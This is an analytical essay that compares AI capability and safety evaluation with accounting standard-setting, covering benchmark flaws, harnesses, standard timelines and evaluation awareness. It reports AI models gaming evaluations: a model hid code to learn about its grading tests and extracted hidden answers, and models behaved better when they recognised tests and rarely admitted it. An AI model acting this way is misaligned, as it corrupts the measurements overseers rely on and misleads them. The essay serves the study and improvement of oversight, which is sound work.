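In June 2026 METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, but the model kept cheating. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness, which is the software, tools and instructions an evaluator uses to run a model. In one task the model hid code in a trial submission to learn about the tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

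| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a result when a test has few tasks. Suppose a test has five very long tasks, and a model solves one honestly, cheats on three and fails one. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the evaluator excludes the three runs with cheating, the rate is 50%, but it is based on only two tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take 16 hours or more.

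A standard-setter could choose one rule, as FASB did for the $300 subscription, but the best rule depends on what the reader wants to know. A customer who needs honest work would want cheating to count as failure. Someone worried that the model could break out of a restricted computer system would see the exploits as evidence of skill, and for that reader 11.3 hours may be too low. A board could reasonably require developers to report both figures and the number of runs in which the model cheated. The time horizons of 11 and 270 hours never converge, unlike the subscription figures. The $300 and $100 also come from the same facts, but the two methods agree by the end of the third year, when the company has earned all the money under either.

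METR's result would be imprecise even with a set rule for counting cheating. When cheating counts as failure, the top of METR's interval is eight times the bottom. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's estimate was 162 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top was nearly five times the bottom.

METR did not consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research, based on the long-term trend in AI and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's conclusion therefore rested partly on the developer's own figures. Financial auditors also rely on their clients' records, but they check those records against outside evidence. OpenAI also reviewed METR's post before publication. METR understood this to be only a check for confidential information and did not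 change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Harnesses

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI flagship model, received two very different scores on the same test on the day it launched in September 2026. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score for each of two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off.

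| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result on the Standard harness.

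OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company turned on the same two features. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once a conversation passed 175,000 characters.

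When Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which Sol used, Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels each one. A standard could require every developer to do the same with little extra work.

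Choosing the headline figure is harder, and involves a trade-off familiar to FASB. The Standard harness makes results easier to compare between developers, but the Provider Adapter may be more relevant because it is closer to how customers use the model. Safety tests also change the developer's incentives. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for the settings that tripled its score on a puzzle game. In a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, the developer would prefer a low score, and a harness that wipes the model's memory after every step would help to produce one. A disclosure rule would let an expert spot a weak harness, but the developer would still need a reason to build a good one.

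### Faulty test questions

OpenAI audited two popular coding benchmarks in 2026 and stopped recommending both. In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a description of a real fault in open-source software and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. Three experts had reviewed each candidate problem before OpenAI released the set of 500 in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each one, and 59.4% had serious flaws.

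Most of the flawed problems had tests that were too strict. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description, so a model that fixed the fault correctly but used a different name would fail. In others, the tests also required fixes for faults that were not in the description.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems OpenAI chose because a model had struggled with them, not of the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. The true share of the benchmark could be higher than 16%, since the other 362 problems did not get the same scrutiny.

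The audit also found that leaked answers make models look better than they are. The problems and their solutions are on the public internet, where developers collect training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of the original solutions or problem descriptions, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Strict tests have the opposite effect, and a reader can't tell from a score how far the two cancel out.

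OpenAI told developers to move to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. A separate panel of engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). Another audit of the whole set, which *LessWrong* published as *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The estimates differ partly because OpenAI included tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes pass, whereas the *LessWrong* audit counted only tasks that a competent model could not expect to solve. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records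 of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Benchmarks can contain serious errors even in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, and released the corrected version in June, as described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to some problems that its competitors can't see.

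Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. That is reassuring if the goal is only to find the best model at mathematics, but safety frameworks usually depend on whether a model has passed a certain level. For example, a developer might promise stronger safeguards once a model scores 50% on a test of dangerous knowledge. If the answer key is wrong for 20 of the 100 questions, a model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions will score about 48%, and the safeguards will not apply. The errors lower every other model's score in the same way, so the ranking would not reveal the problem.

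A standard could require an independent review of the questions and set a rule for withdrawing a test when too many are found to be faulty. The review could still miss some faults, since three experts had approved each of the flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI points out that newer models are making such flaws easier to find, so repeated reviews should catch more of them.

### Whether tests measure what they claim to

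A test can have correct answers, a published harness and a clear scoring rule, and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The broadest review is *Measuring what Matters* by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), who searched the papers of six leading conferences for new language-model benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts then assessed the 445 that qualified.

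About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure. Nearly half of those definitions were contested, particularly in work on alignment, where people understand terms such as "harmlessness" in different ways. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Companies don't report margins of error for their profits either, but when they value an asset without market evidence, accounting standards require them to disclose the main assumptions behind the estimate.

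In the review, two experts independently assessed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a standard asked auditors to judge construct validity in general terms, they would therefore give rather different answers. The review's checklist includes narrower requirements that would be easier to audit, such as stating a definition and comparing results on the new dataset with those on an old one.

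Whereas Bean and colleagues studied how researchers design benchmarks, Desai and colleagues used benchmark results to check whether tests of the same property rank models in a similar order, as they should. After dropping eight benchmarks with technical problems, they compared the remaining 48. Tests of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly agreed with one another, but tests of safety often did not. Among benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, for recognising unsafe content and for bias, many pairs had correlations near or below zero, so the model that looked safest on one test could look quite unsafe on another with the same label.

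BBQ, a widely used bias test, seems to measure reasoning. It gives a model a short passage, such as one in which Maria and John go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just be bad at noticing that it lacks information. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning tests than with their scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that developers report when they release a model.

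The grading method also had an influence. Some benchmarks use one AI model to grade another's free-text answers. Whether two benchmarks shared this method was a better predictor of how well they agreed than whether they claimed to measure the same thing.

These results do not mean that every safety test is bad. Bias may be several different properties, in which case two good tests could disagree, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. Some tests also did what their designers intended. Benchmarks for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) were clearly distinct from benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, and models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other.

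A standard-setter could make developers' bias reports easier to compare by defining three or four kinds of bias and naming a test for each. But a standard can also lead every developer to report the same wrong measure. If one had named BBQ accuracy as the measure of bias, developers could have improved their reported figures by making their models better at reasoning, without making them fairer.

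### How reliable audited accounts are

Company audits also often fail inspection. Each year the PCAOB inspects a sample of audits and reports how often the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for the opinion it signed. The rate across all inspected firms was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest American firms, it was 26% and then 20%. These rates are a poor guide to how many accounts are wrong, partly because inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, and partly because an auditor can skip a step and still approve accurate accounts. For example, an audit is deficient if nobody counted the stock in a warehouse, even if all the stock is there.

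Restatements come closer to a count of wrong accounts. A company restates when it finds a material error in its published accounts, meaning an error that could change a reader's decision. The US General Accounting Office counted 92 restatements in 1997 and 225 in 2001, and found that about one in ten listed companies restated at least once between January 1997 and June 2002. The number kept rising after Sarbanes-Oxley and peaked in 2006. Companies and auditors were testing internal controls far more thoroughly than before, so much of that increase probably reflects better detection.

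Restatements jumped again in 2021 for a different reason. The research firm Audit Analytics counted nearly 1,500 that year, up from fewer than 400 in 2020. Most came from special-purpose acquisition companies, shells that raise money to buy another business. In April 2021 the SEC's staff said that many of these companies had wrongly classified their warrants, which give investors the right to buy shares later. Hundreds of companies and their auditors had misread the same rules. Because the companies all reported under GAAP, the regulator could identify the error in all of them with one statement, and they had to correct their published figures.

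Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, estimated how much misreporting goes undetected by studying companies that had used Arthur Andersen. When the firm collapsed after Enron, its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had begun earlier. The researchers concluded that in normal times only about a third of corporate frauds are detected, and that around 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any given year.

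Each figure measures a different kind of fault, so comparing these rates with the benchmark figures would not show which profession does better.

| Figure | What the reviewers examined | What counted as a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 39% of inspected audits (PCAOB, 2024) | Audits chosen mostly because they looked risky | Too little evidence behind the auditor's opinion |
| About 10% of listed US companies (January 1997 to June 2002) | Restatement announcements by listed companies | An error in published accounts that led to a restatement |
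| 59.4% of audited problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 138 problems that one model often failed | A test or description that could make correct work fail |
| 27.4% or 34.1% of tasks (SWE-bench Pro) | All 731 tasks by software, then 286 in depth | A flaw that could fail good work or pass bad work |
| 42% of problems (FrontierMath) | The whole set | An error that Epoch AI corrected, or a problem it removed |

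The benchmark figures describe faults in the tests themselves, and the PCAOB's inspections have no close equivalent. AI also has no equivalent of the restatement count, because developers have no common rule about when to correct a system card. When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, no standard required developers to flag the scores they had already published.

Bank regulation is a closer parallel to AI safety than profit figures are, because banks have to estimate risk. Regulators require a bank to hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets, so a safe loan of €100 might count as €20 and a risky one as €100. Large banks may use their own models to set many of these weights. In 2013 the Basel Committee, a global group of bank supervisors, asked 32 international banks to assess the same hypothetical portfolios of loans to governments, banks and companies.

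The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. The Committee calculated that these differences could move a bank's reported capital ratio up to two percentage points above or below a benchmark of 10%, although 22 of the 32 banks were within one point. For example, a bank with €10 billion of capital would report a ratio of 8% if its loans came to €125 billion after risk weighting, but 12% if it judged the same loans less risky and arrived at €83 billion.

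The banks were applying a detailed international standard, and supervisors could inspect their models. Their estimates still diverged, partly because large companies and governments rarely default, so the banks had few past losses to learn from. A developer estimating the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic has even less evidence. In 2017 the Committee limited the problem by setting a floor, under which a bank's own models may not bring its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the Committee's standard formulas give. A board for AI safety could similarly limit how far a developer's favourable estimate may depart from a common cautious one. This would make reports harder to manipulate, but the common estimate would still come from someone's judgement.

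### Errors a standard would leave in place

Rules on scoring, harnesses and faulty questions would remove a good part of the disagreement between evaluators, but they would help much less when a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that training models not to act covertly against their instructions had sharply reduced covert actions. But the trained models also reasoned more often about being tested, and further experiments indicated that this awareness was making them behave better. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* had found a similar pattern in GPT-5, which took fewer covert actions when it showed awareness of being evaluated.

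Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them which was which. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models in the study.

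This measurement has familiar weaknesses. Rewording the questions could change a model's score by up to 0.08, while the best and worst models differed by 0.13. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, which shows what they can recognise when prompted but not whether they think about it unprompted. The method also assumes that the models answer honestly. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

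Evaluators cannot reliably tell from what a model writes during a test whether it has recognised the test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results from Britain's AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said it was aware of being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

Suppose a model deceives its user in 2% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 12% of those it classifies as real. If it classifies 80% of tests correctly, an auditor will measure a deception rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%. If it mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests, its rate in use will be 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 12% = 11%. A second auditor using the same harness and scoring rule will also get about 4%. The result would be verifiable in FASB's sense, but both auditors would understate the rate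 in use by a factor of nearly three.

Companies also make themselves look better for inspection. In 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers temporarily moved about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet around the end of each quarter, when it had to report. Lehman's staff had to arrange these transactions, which left a record, and anyone who looked at the balance sheet a week later could see the difference. A model that recognises a test can change its own behaviour, and it leaves no comparable record of how it would have behaved otherwise.

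Evaluators are trying to get round this. One method takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the model under test write a new one, so that nearly all of its input comes from real use. When Li and colleagues tried it, traces of the original model's style remained even after they had replaced the last nine messages. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including the ability to examine a model's internal workings. A standard could require developers to grant this access and, as Li and colleagues recommend, to report how easily their models recognise each test, so that readers would at least know which results to distrust. Evaluators may sometimes have to report that a test failed. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo cited evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6.

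METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported bad behaviour and would probably have noticed worse. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since they could have learned to hide it. A standard can specify how to count misbehaviour, but the auditor would still have to judge whether a low count meant that a model misbehaved less or hid it better.

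Evaluators can also miss a capability that nobody has yet found how to elicit. On one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six after OpenAI changed the harness. Anyone relying on the leaderboard would have underestimated a model already in public use. Financial auditors face a similar problem when they look for debts that a company has left out of its books. They check the payments the company made after year-end, because most debts are eventually billed. The nearest equivalent for an AI auditor is to watch what users get a model to do after its release, when they already have access to the capability.

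## Timing records: how long standards take and how fast AI capability changes

A rule about harnesses or scoring helps only if it comes into force while developers still run the tests it covers. Accounting boards usually spend years writing a standard and then give companies more years to prepare for it. In *Accounting Standard Setting in a Rapidly Evolving Business Environment*, Paul Munter (2023), then the SEC's chief accountant, urged FASB to finish its projects before market developments overtook them. He pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires FASB to have procedures for dealing promptly with new issues. AI models change faster than most of the businesses he had in mind, so an AI board on FASB's timetable could end up writing rules for models that nobody uses any more.

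### How long six accounting projects took

Timing starts when a board adds a project to its agenda, which at FASB requires a majority vote. The effective dates below are for large listed companies whose financial year begins in January.

| Project | On the agenda | Issued | In effect | Agenda to issue | Agenda to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance contracts (IASB) | September 2001 | May 2017 | January 2023 | 15 years 8 months | 21 years 4 months |
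| Revenue recognition (joint) | June 2002 | May 2014 | January 2018 | 11 years 11 months | 15 years 7 months |
| Leases (joint) | about 2006 | 2016 | 2019 | about 10 years | about 13 years |
| Credit losses (FASB) | before 2010 draft | June 2016 | January 2020 | about 6 years or more | over 9 years |
| Internal-use software (FASB) | June 2022 | September 2025 | January 2028 | 3 years 3 months | 5 years 7 months |
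| Crypto assets (FASB) | May 2022 | December 2023 | January 2025 | 1 year 7 months | 2 years 8 months |

Two of these figures are imprecise. Accounting Today's *FASB admits leases standard was costlier than expected* says only that the boards worked on leases for about a decade. The credit-loss figure understates the true duration because it counts from FASB's first public draft.

The insurance project began before its agenda date, under a predecessor of the IASB in 1997, according to the IASB's *History of the project*. The IASB could not finish in time for the many companies that adopted its standards in 2005, so it issued an interim standard that let insurers keep a wide range of existing practices. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 17 Insurance Contracts* gives March 2004 as the date of issue. The interim standard stayed in use for almost 19 years, and a temporary AI standard meant to last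 only until a better one is ready might also remain for a long time.

The crypto asset standard was the quickest, though FASB started late. It declined to take up the subject in October 2020 because too few companies were affected, Compliance Week reported, and reversed that decision in May 2022, after more companies had begun to consider buying bitcoin. It published a draft in March 2023 and received 83 comment letters, nearly all broadly supportive (FASB 2023). The main change was to require companies to report crypto assets at fair value, using measurement rules that already existed and were well understood.

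FASB also saved time by keeping the standard's scope narrow. More than a quarter of the respondents wanted it to cover tokens that give their holder a right to other crypto assets. FASB refused, and respondents who supported the narrow scope did so partly because it would let the board finish on time. About two years after issuing the standard, FASB opened a new project to cover some of those tokens, according to WICPA's *FASB takes up new crypto transfers project* (2025). An AI board would struggle to match FASB's 19 months, since it would have no market price to use and could expect much more opposition.

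### Where the time goes

Public consultation accounts for little of the delay. The IASB normally gives the public 120 days to comment on a draft, according to IAS Plus' *IASB due process*. The revenue project's three comment periods took up about 14 months of its nearly 12 years, based on the dates in IAS Plus' *Revenue recognition*. Halving them would have saved about seven months. The boards had spent six and a half years on the project before they published even a discussion paper. IAS Plus' *IFRS 17* lists three comment periods for the insurance project, which also total between 14 and 15 months, while almost four years passed between the second draft and the final standard.

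Standard-setters spend most of a project deciding what the rule should be. In its software project, for example, FASB abandoned its first ideas. American companies had been following a rule from 1998 that divided a software project into stages and treated the costs of each stage differently. Programmers have since largely switched to "agile" methods, in which they plan, write and test in short repeated cycles, so their projects have no clear stages. FASB's *Accounting for and Disclosure of Software Costs* (2024) shows that the board considered a single model for all software costs, a dual model, and charging everything as an expense. According to KPMG, no consensus developed around the larger changes. In March 2024 the board settled for limited improvements to the old rule. Reaching that decision took 21 of the project's 39 months.

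Opposition adds to the work of setting a standard. For its credit losses standard, FASB received more than 3,360 comment letters on two drafts, held more than 95 meetings with preparers and met more than 200 users of accounts. FASB's trustees have at times deliberately slowed the board. In 1991 they restored a supermajority voting rule to try to hold back controversial standards, and in 2002 they returned to a simple majority, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board (1973 – present)*.

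Companies then need time to change their software and controls. They told FASB that they could not be ready for the revenue standard in time, partly because the boards were already proposing changes to it. FASB postponed the standard by a year, and two members voted for a two-year delay, as FM magazine's *FASB delays revenue recognition effective date by one year* reports. The IASB postponed its insurance standard by two years.

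Both boards also review major standards after they take effect. FASB and IASB's *Overview of Post-implementation Reviews* (2024) explains that the IASB waits until companies have applied a standard for at least 24 months, and that FASB monitors a standard until at least three years after its last effective date. The review of the leases standard, for example, found that it had cost companies far more than FASB expected. An AI board would need to review its standards much sooner, perhaps after the first round of reports, because the tests in them might be outdated within two years.

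### The faster routes

In 1984 FASB formed the Emerging Issues Task Force, a committee of 10 to 15 members, because its ordinary process could be too slow for new problems. The task force handles narrow issues that it can resolve within existing GAAP. It reaches a consensus if no more than three members object, and FASB then has to ratify the result. This works because there is already a body of GAAP to interpret, whereas a task force for AI safety would have nothing to interpret until a board had written the main standard.

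The SEC's staff can move faster still by issuing bulletins that explain how they read the rules. Crowe's *Our outlook on the FASB research and technical agendas* (2022) notes that they published one on companies that hold crypto assets for customers on 31 March 2022, six weeks before FASB put crypto assets on its agenda. The bulletin told those companies to record a liability for the assets they were safeguarding. Banks objected strongly, and the staff withdrew it in January 2025. The staff had moved quickly by skipping public consultation, and the guidance lasted less than three years. FASB can also move quickly, and in 2009 it changed its fair value rules within three weeks under pressure from Congress.

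### Whether accounting's subject changes slowly

The history of derivatives suggests that standards can take this long even when business is changing quickly. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. FASB took up financial instruments in 1986 and issued its general standard on derivatives in 1998, which most companies first applied in 2001. According to surveys by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the face value of outstanding swaps and related contracts rose from about $0.9 trillion at the end of 1987 to about $51 trillion at the end of 1998. It doubled nearly six times in 11 years, or about once every 22 months.

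Before FASB decided how derivatives should enter the balance sheet, it issued standards in 1990, 1991 and 1994 that made companies disclose more to investors about their financial instruments, such as the amounts involved, the risks and the fair values. It could do this because the unit being measured, such as a swap on $10 million of debt, stayed the same as the market grew.

Off-balance-sheet entities turned out worse. A company can set up a separate entity for a single deal. If it does not have to consolidate that entity (include it in its own accounts), the entity's debts stay off its balance sheet. FASB put consolidation on its agenda in 1982 and still had no general answer for such entities in 2001. Around 1990, the Emerging Issues Task Force dealt with certain leasing deals, for which the SEC's staff required outside investors to provide at least 3% of the entity's capital. Companies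 began to treat this figure as a general test. With $3 million of outside money, a company could then keep $97 million of debt off its balance sheet in an entity with $100 million of assets. Enron used many such entities, and in November 2001 it admitted that one of them, Chewco, had not met even the 3% test. FASB replaced the rule in January 2003, about 13 months after Enron's bankruptcy and 21 years after putting consolidation on its agenda.

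When finance changes quickly, accounting standards fall behind. *How does the FASB make decisions?* (Jiang, Wang and Wangerin, 2018) examines all 211 standards that FASB issued between 1973 and 2014 and finds that the board returned to financial instruments more often than to any other topic. The reason the board gave most often for starting a project was to reduce inconsistent practice, which means it usually acts after companies have begun to account for the same things differently. This delay is tolerable when the worst result is a few years of accounts that are hard to compare, but it would be less tolerable if AI developers disagreed about how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons.

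### How fast AI capability changes

Estimates of how fast AI capability is growing depend on the measure and the period. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the 50% time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025, and every 89 days since 2024. It later corrected a modelling error that had inflated the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% time horizon, and Anthropic wrote in June of a doubling "roughly every four months".

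If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over a project of *T* months. During a 24-month project, a quantity that doubles every four months goes through six doublings and grows 64-fold. If it doubles every seven months, it goes through about 3.4 doublings and grows 11-fold.

| Length of project | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
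|---|---|---|
| 19 months (crypto assets, agenda to issue) | 27-fold | 7-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 39 months (software, agenda to issue) | about 860-fold | 48-fold |

At 89 days per doubling, growth over 24 months would be nearly 300-fold. A board could hardly write a threshold that suited both 11-fold and 300-fold growth.

Nobody could currently confirm the larger multiples in the table. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, after an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had reached "at least 16 hours". If a board began work when the best models had a horizon of one hour, a 64-fold increase would take them to 64 hours, four times METR's limit for reliable measurement. The multiples in the table extend past trends and are not forecasts.

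On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a board took two years over a standard, the best score would rise by 28 points at that rate, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 (125.8 in March 2023) and GPT-5 (150 in August 2025). This steadier rise is consistent with the doublings in task length, since each extra point may correspond to a constant percentage increase in length.

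AI capability tests quickly stop being useful. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5% at its release in March 2026, and less than six months later Astra scored 62.7% on the same standard harness. SWE-bench Verified lasted about 18 months before OpenAI stopped recommending it. If a board had started work on a standard based on FrontierMath the day the tier launched, and moved as fast as FASB did on crypto assets, it would have issued the standard in February 2027, five months after the test stopped being useful.

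A saturated test can still serve some purposes. If a safety framework requires stronger safeguards above a score of 50%, the test can still show which models need them, even if several score 98%. But a board would often have to choose the threshold before anyone knew what a given score meant in practice, and by the time it knew, all the leading models might be above it.

### The timetables of AI rules

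Legislators have not been faster than accounting boards. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were to apply from 2 August 2026. The details would come from harmonised standards, which are technical documents; a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

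An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the EU's main rules for high-risk AI were due to apply, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). If the date does not move again, the main rules will have taken six years and eight months from proposal to application. FASB and the IASB also postpone standards, but they choose an effective date once they know what the standard contains, whereas the EU set its date before the standards were written.

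Illinois's audits of frontier developers start in 2028, at least 15 months after October 2026. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow about 13-fold by then, or about fourfold if doubling takes seven months. Auditors can prepare for that growth if their job is to check how a developer tests its models and whether it follows its own policies, but it would be much harder if they had to learn a fixed set of tests in advance.

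### Rules that could keep up

A board could write rules about the form of disclosure without setting capability thresholds. It might require a developer to name each test and harness, report every run, give a margin of error and state what changes would invalidate the result. These requirements would not become obsolete when models improve. FASB did something similar with derivatives in the early 1990s, and later with software. Its 2025 rule replaces the project stages with a test of whether managers have committed to fund the software and will probably finish it and use it as intended. The Journal of Accountancy's *Accounting for software* notes that this should also suit development methods that companies have yet to adopt.

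Such rules leave more to judgement. Two companies can disagree about whether a project will "probably" be finished, just as two developers could disagree about which tests are relevant enough to report. Nor can a developer use a rule on form to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. But FASB's work never included decisions of that kind, and a board that doesn't make them can take two years over a standard without much harm.

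A board could list the tests developers should run in a numbered annex, so that the main standard changes rarely and the annex perhaps twice a year. FASB already separates its rules from its amendments. Since 2009 it has kept all its authoritative standards in one Codification, which it revises through Accounting Standards Updates. A committee like the Emerging Issues Task Force could remove faulty tests from the annex or add harder ones, subject to the board's approval. The limits on its authority would matter, because replacing one coding test with a better one is a narrow change, while deciding what score should trigger stronger safeguards is a policy decision. The 3% test shows the risk of a number meant for a narrow question becoming the general rule.

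Neither solution helps when an accurate audit becomes outdated within two months. An auditor's opinion on a company's 2025 accounts covers a period that has ended, so nothing the company does in 2026 makes it false. An AI audit usually concerns a model that people will use after the audit, possibly with new tools, new instructions or further training. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-changing areas, such as governance, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of fast-changing ones, such as how the model responds to outside users.

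Suppose an auditor finds in March that a model without internet access cannot break into a company's network. In May the developer gives the model a web browser. The finding lapses, and the developer can't cite it until someone repeats the test. Accounting has a rough equivalent. When a listed American company concludes that investors should no longer rely on its published accounts, it must announce this within four business days. But that rule deals with errors in the original accounts, while a lapsed AI finding may have been correct when the auditor made it.

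It is hard to decide which changes to a model should cancel a finding. Developers adjust their models constantly. If every adjustment cancels a finding, most findings will be void most of the time and readers will stop paying attention to them. If only important adjustments do, the developer is the first to judge what is important, and it has a reason to call a change minor. The auditor could set the triggers in advance, such as a new tool, further training beyond a certain amount of compute, or a shift of more than five points on a short nightly test. These triggers would miss some changes, and they would also miss new ways users find to misuse an unchanged model, unless the incident reviews picked those up. An expiry date that sometimes comes too late is still better than none, and this is one of the few proposals that could not have come from accounting.

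### What frequent revision costs

Each new version of a test makes it harder to compare one model with another, or this year's model with last year's. METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, adding more long ones. Its estimates for two models changed as follows, in minutes.

| | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 relative to GPT-5 | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |

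Neither model had changed. A reader who compared GPT-5's figure from the old tasks with Claude Opus 4.5's from the new ones would conclude that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.3 times as long, a larger gap than either set of tasks supports. METR corrected recent values in March, so anyone tracking these models had to replace the numbers again within two months of the revision. METR had good reasons for both changes, since the old set had too few long tasks to measure the newest models.

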